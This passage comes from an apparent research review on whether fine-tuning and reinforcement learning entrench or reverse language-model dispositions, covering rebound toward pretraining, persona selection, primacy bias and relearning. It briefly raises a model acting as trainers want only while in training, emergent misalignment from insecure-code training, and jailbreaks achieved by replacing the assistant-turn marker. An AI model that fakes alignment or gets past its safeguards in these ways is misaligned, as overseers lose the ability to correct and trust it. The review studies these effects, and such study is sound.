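Their first experiment tests whether fine-tuning is easier to reverse than to continue:

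1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on a dataset in three equal parts, and save a copy after each part.
2. Collect the copies' answers to a set of held-out prompts.
3. Train an earlier copy on a later copy's answers (the forward direction) and a later copy on an earlier copy's answers (the inverse direction).

The inverse direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were wide, such as 0.227 against 0.323, and others tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions use different target texts, some of which may be easier to predict, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the model was easier to move. The later copy had also recently been in the earlier copy's state, so the test may partly measure how easily a model returns to any recent state.

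In a second experiment, models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. In models that had seen more examples in the first stage, the first behaviour declined faster at the start of the second stage and then levelled off. The initial decline was also faster in larger models. A shortage of units would suggest the reverse, since Harwani and Zheng found that early data did less lasting harm in larger networks. The decline was also faster in versions of one model with longer pretraining. That fits elasticity, but it equally fits the growing fragility that Springer and colleagues found after long pretraining, which affects old abilities of all kinds.

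Minder and colleagues trained models on the same text in different orders, and the models ended up with different priorities. Elasticity alone also can't explain this difference.

Later work has looked for the pull toward pretrained behaviour in individual training examples. Bach and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far a fine-tuned Qwen model's predictions were from those of its pretrained and aligned versions. After training on examples with large gradients, the model was closer to the pretrained version (0.14) than to the aligned one (0.25). After training on examples with medium-sized gradients, it was about equally far from both (0.18 and 0.17). Many of the large-gradient examples required very short answers, whereas the aligned model usually wrote long ones, so part of the apparent return to pretrained behaviour may be a change of style.

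Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, calculate how a single training step changes behaviour. Let s be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, with answers one token long and no spillover between different tokens, s changes in proportion to s(1 − s) times the sum of two forces. A driving force depends on the new data, and a rebound force depends only on the model's present answers:

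rebound = −s · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) · Σ bⱼ²

Here aᵢ is the share of aligned answers that are answer i, and bⱼ is the share of misaligned answers that are answer j. Suppose s is 0.9 and the misaligned answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If the model has only one aligned answer, the rebound is −0.89. If its aligned answers are also spread evenly over ten, the rebound is −0.08. On this account, behaviour learned from narrow data should be much easier to reverse than behaviour learned from varied data.

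In experiments with Llama and Gemma models, Huang and colleagues found that models trained on safe answers from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied answers, even when compared at the same level of safety. The difference appeared even when the later training data had nothing to do with safety. The variety of the alignment data therefore matters as well as its volume.

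The rebound also worked in the other direction, and models fine-tuned into broad misbehaviour returned to normal after a few steps of harmless training. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, then trained them back until their safety scores matched the starting point. These models still gave the safe answers from training a higher probability than the original model did, and the difference tended to grow with the length of the safety training. Elasticity, the pull towards pretraining, is compatible with this difference but doesn't explain it.

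### Choosing among characters

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, because predicting text well requires predicting the people who write it or appear in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, behaviour can change quickly when the model switches to a different character, while the set of characters it can simulate stays much as it was after pretraining.

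A strict version of the idea treats fine-tuning as weighing evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and that a malicious character is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code unasked. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by 50, so after two examples they are 2.5 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful character would write it too, so the odds hardly change.

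Real fine-tuning is less exact but shows the same pattern. Training a model on insecure code can cause broad misbehaviour, but Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which this effect disappeared once the training prompts explicitly requested such code. They also cite evidence that the direction in a model's internal activity that marks the Assistant exists before post-training, when it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters.

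The strict version of this account predicts that post-training can never select a character that pretraining failed to supply, because evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero. Minder and colleagues similarly argue from their own results that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining.

Some variations on their reflections support this. When the comments in the pretraining documents were in the third person or were plain summaries, a 1.7-billion-parameter model followed the constitution about as poorly as a model trained without any comments. Information about the documents was evidently not enough, and a first-person speaker with values seems to have mattered. But the team used only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, so we can't tell from the results what more extensive post-training could build from scratch.

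Marks and colleagues consider the strict version too strong, and they are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. In one of their tests, a prompt described a coin flip that would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers and a harmful one. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent of the time. Across many such prompts, its pretrained version typically gave each outcome a probability of around 50 percent. Post-training had therefore changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues also expect that larger amounts of post-training will give more opportunity for goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no character.

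A capable model might also preserve its dispositions by acting as its trainers want only while it is in training.

### When a model produces its own training data

An agent in reinforcement learning collects its own experience, so its early habits affect the data it collects later. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million more data points, the robot had still not recovered.

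Nikishin and colleagues studied a robot that had failed to learn to run because its network made nine updates for every step the robot took. They gave its recorded experience to a new network with random weights, which quickly learned to run. The failing robot had therefore collected enough useful data, despite running badly, but could no longer learn from it. Periodically resetting the network while keeping the recorded experience raised the typical score on a set of robot tasks from 501 to 656.

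In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of overtraining on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it 200 times on one small batch of mathematical preference data, then normally on the rest. Its performance in mathematics did not recover from the early overfitting. They suggest that an overfitted model also compounds the damage by writing poorer answers for its own later training. However, they did not train a fresh model on those answers, so their experiment can't separate the effect of poor data from that of a reduced ability to learn.

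Their remedy regularly mixes the model's current weights with its weights from before fine-tuning. This should weaken habits learned early in fine-tuning, but it would also pull the model back towards any disposition it had from pretraining.

In reinforcement learning, language models often learn only from answers they have just written. Suppose a model almost always gives a habitual answer, which earns a reward of 0, and gives a better answer, which earns 1, with probability p = sigmoid(z). If the model imitates examples of the better answer, z grows at the rate 1 − p. Under basic reinforcement learning, z grows on average at the rate p(1 − p). The extra factor of p appears because the model has to produce the better answer before training can reward it.

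Let p be the probability that a model produces the behaviour that would replace an early habit. If p starts at 0.01, imitation learning takes 5.6 units of time to raise it to one half, and reinforcement learning takes 108. If p starts at 0.0001, imitation takes 10 units and reinforcement takes about 10,000. An early habit can therefore last under reinforcement learning even though a modest set of examples would remove it.

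More general results agree. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that improving significantly on a pretrained model can require exponentially many reward checks in the worst case when only final outcomes earn a reward. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes the same limit in terms of the situations the current model reaches, since those are where reinforcement learning changes its behaviour. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) adds that the outcome depends on luck near the threshold between success and failure, so a single training run can mislead in either direction.

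In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining itself imposes such a limit. They pretrained a network on handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming digits correctly. They counted the images that the network got right at least once in several attempts. This number eventually fell when reinforcement learning started from the pretrained network, but not when it started from random weights. The network also took longer to learn the rare digits when the pretraining data was more uneven.

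They also examined language models trained on mathematics and code, building a linear approximation of each model around its starting weights. This approximation can reuse existing features but can't form new ones. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, it gave almost the same predictions as the real model, with a KL divergence between 0.04 and 0.13. For two models trained by imitation, the divergence was about 13 and 18. The models differed in their training data, so this is a rough comparison of the two methods, but it does show that reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers while leaving its features nearly unchanged.

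*Select and Improve* (2026) found, compatibly, that reinforcement learning in a controlled setting made a reasoning pattern more common by getting the model to use the best strategy it already had. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that pretrained models often catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem.

Training can sometimes overcome this limit. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model only on problems it found hard, it began to solve problems that the original model had never solved, but it got worse at easy ones. These studies concern mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Applying them to honesty assumes that models produce honest answers as rarely as correct proofs, which may be true of a model that habitually flatters but not of most models.

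### Changed answers and removed dispositions

The main objection to the idea that behaviour becomes entrenched is that fine-tuning often changes it immediately. Bach and colleagues cite work in which as few as ten examples compromised a model's safety. This should not be possible if dispositions are as firmly fixed as the coarse filters of a network trained on blurred images.

This objection is weakened by the fact that many of the best-known cases involve safety behaviour that developers added late in training, with little data. Losing a late disposition is little evidence of how strong an early one is. The early disposition may even return when the late one is lost, as elasticity predicts.

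A change in a model's usual answers also does not show that the disposition behind them is gone. If the disposition is gone, the model should relearn it no faster than a model that never had it would learn it, and it should not reappear in situations that the corrective training did not cover.

Huang and colleagues measured relearning by training models towards a behaviour, then back, then towards it again. For a fair comparison, they started the third stage from versions whose behaviour scores were close to the original model's. Models with a longer first stage still learned faster in the third. This held for safe answers, broad misbehaviour, and both positive and negative film reviews.

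Their explanation is that a behaviour score measures how often a model's answers are safe, but not which safe and unsafe answers the model has learned to favour. Reverse training can return the score to its starting value without restoring the original preferences, and the remaining differences make the old behaviour easier to learn again.

This is good evidence that models can behave the same way despite having different training histories. But all three stages took place after pretraining, so relearning speed doesn't show that early learning is special. It also doesn't prove that a disposition still affects behaviour. A model that never flatters in any situation, but would relearn flattery quickly, no longer has the disposition, though it has kept a trace of it.

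Behaviour in unfamiliar situations is a more direct test. After GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, for example, such tests showed that corrective training had only narrowed the conditions in which the model misbehaved.

Minder and colleagues found that models' refusals depended more on the familiar conversation format than their values did. Without changing the finished models, they replaced the marker that opens the assistant's turn with an unfamiliar one. The models became easy to jailbreak, but their choices in moral dilemmas and on questions about the constitution hardly changed. Testing only in the familiar format would therefore have overstated how stable the refusals were.
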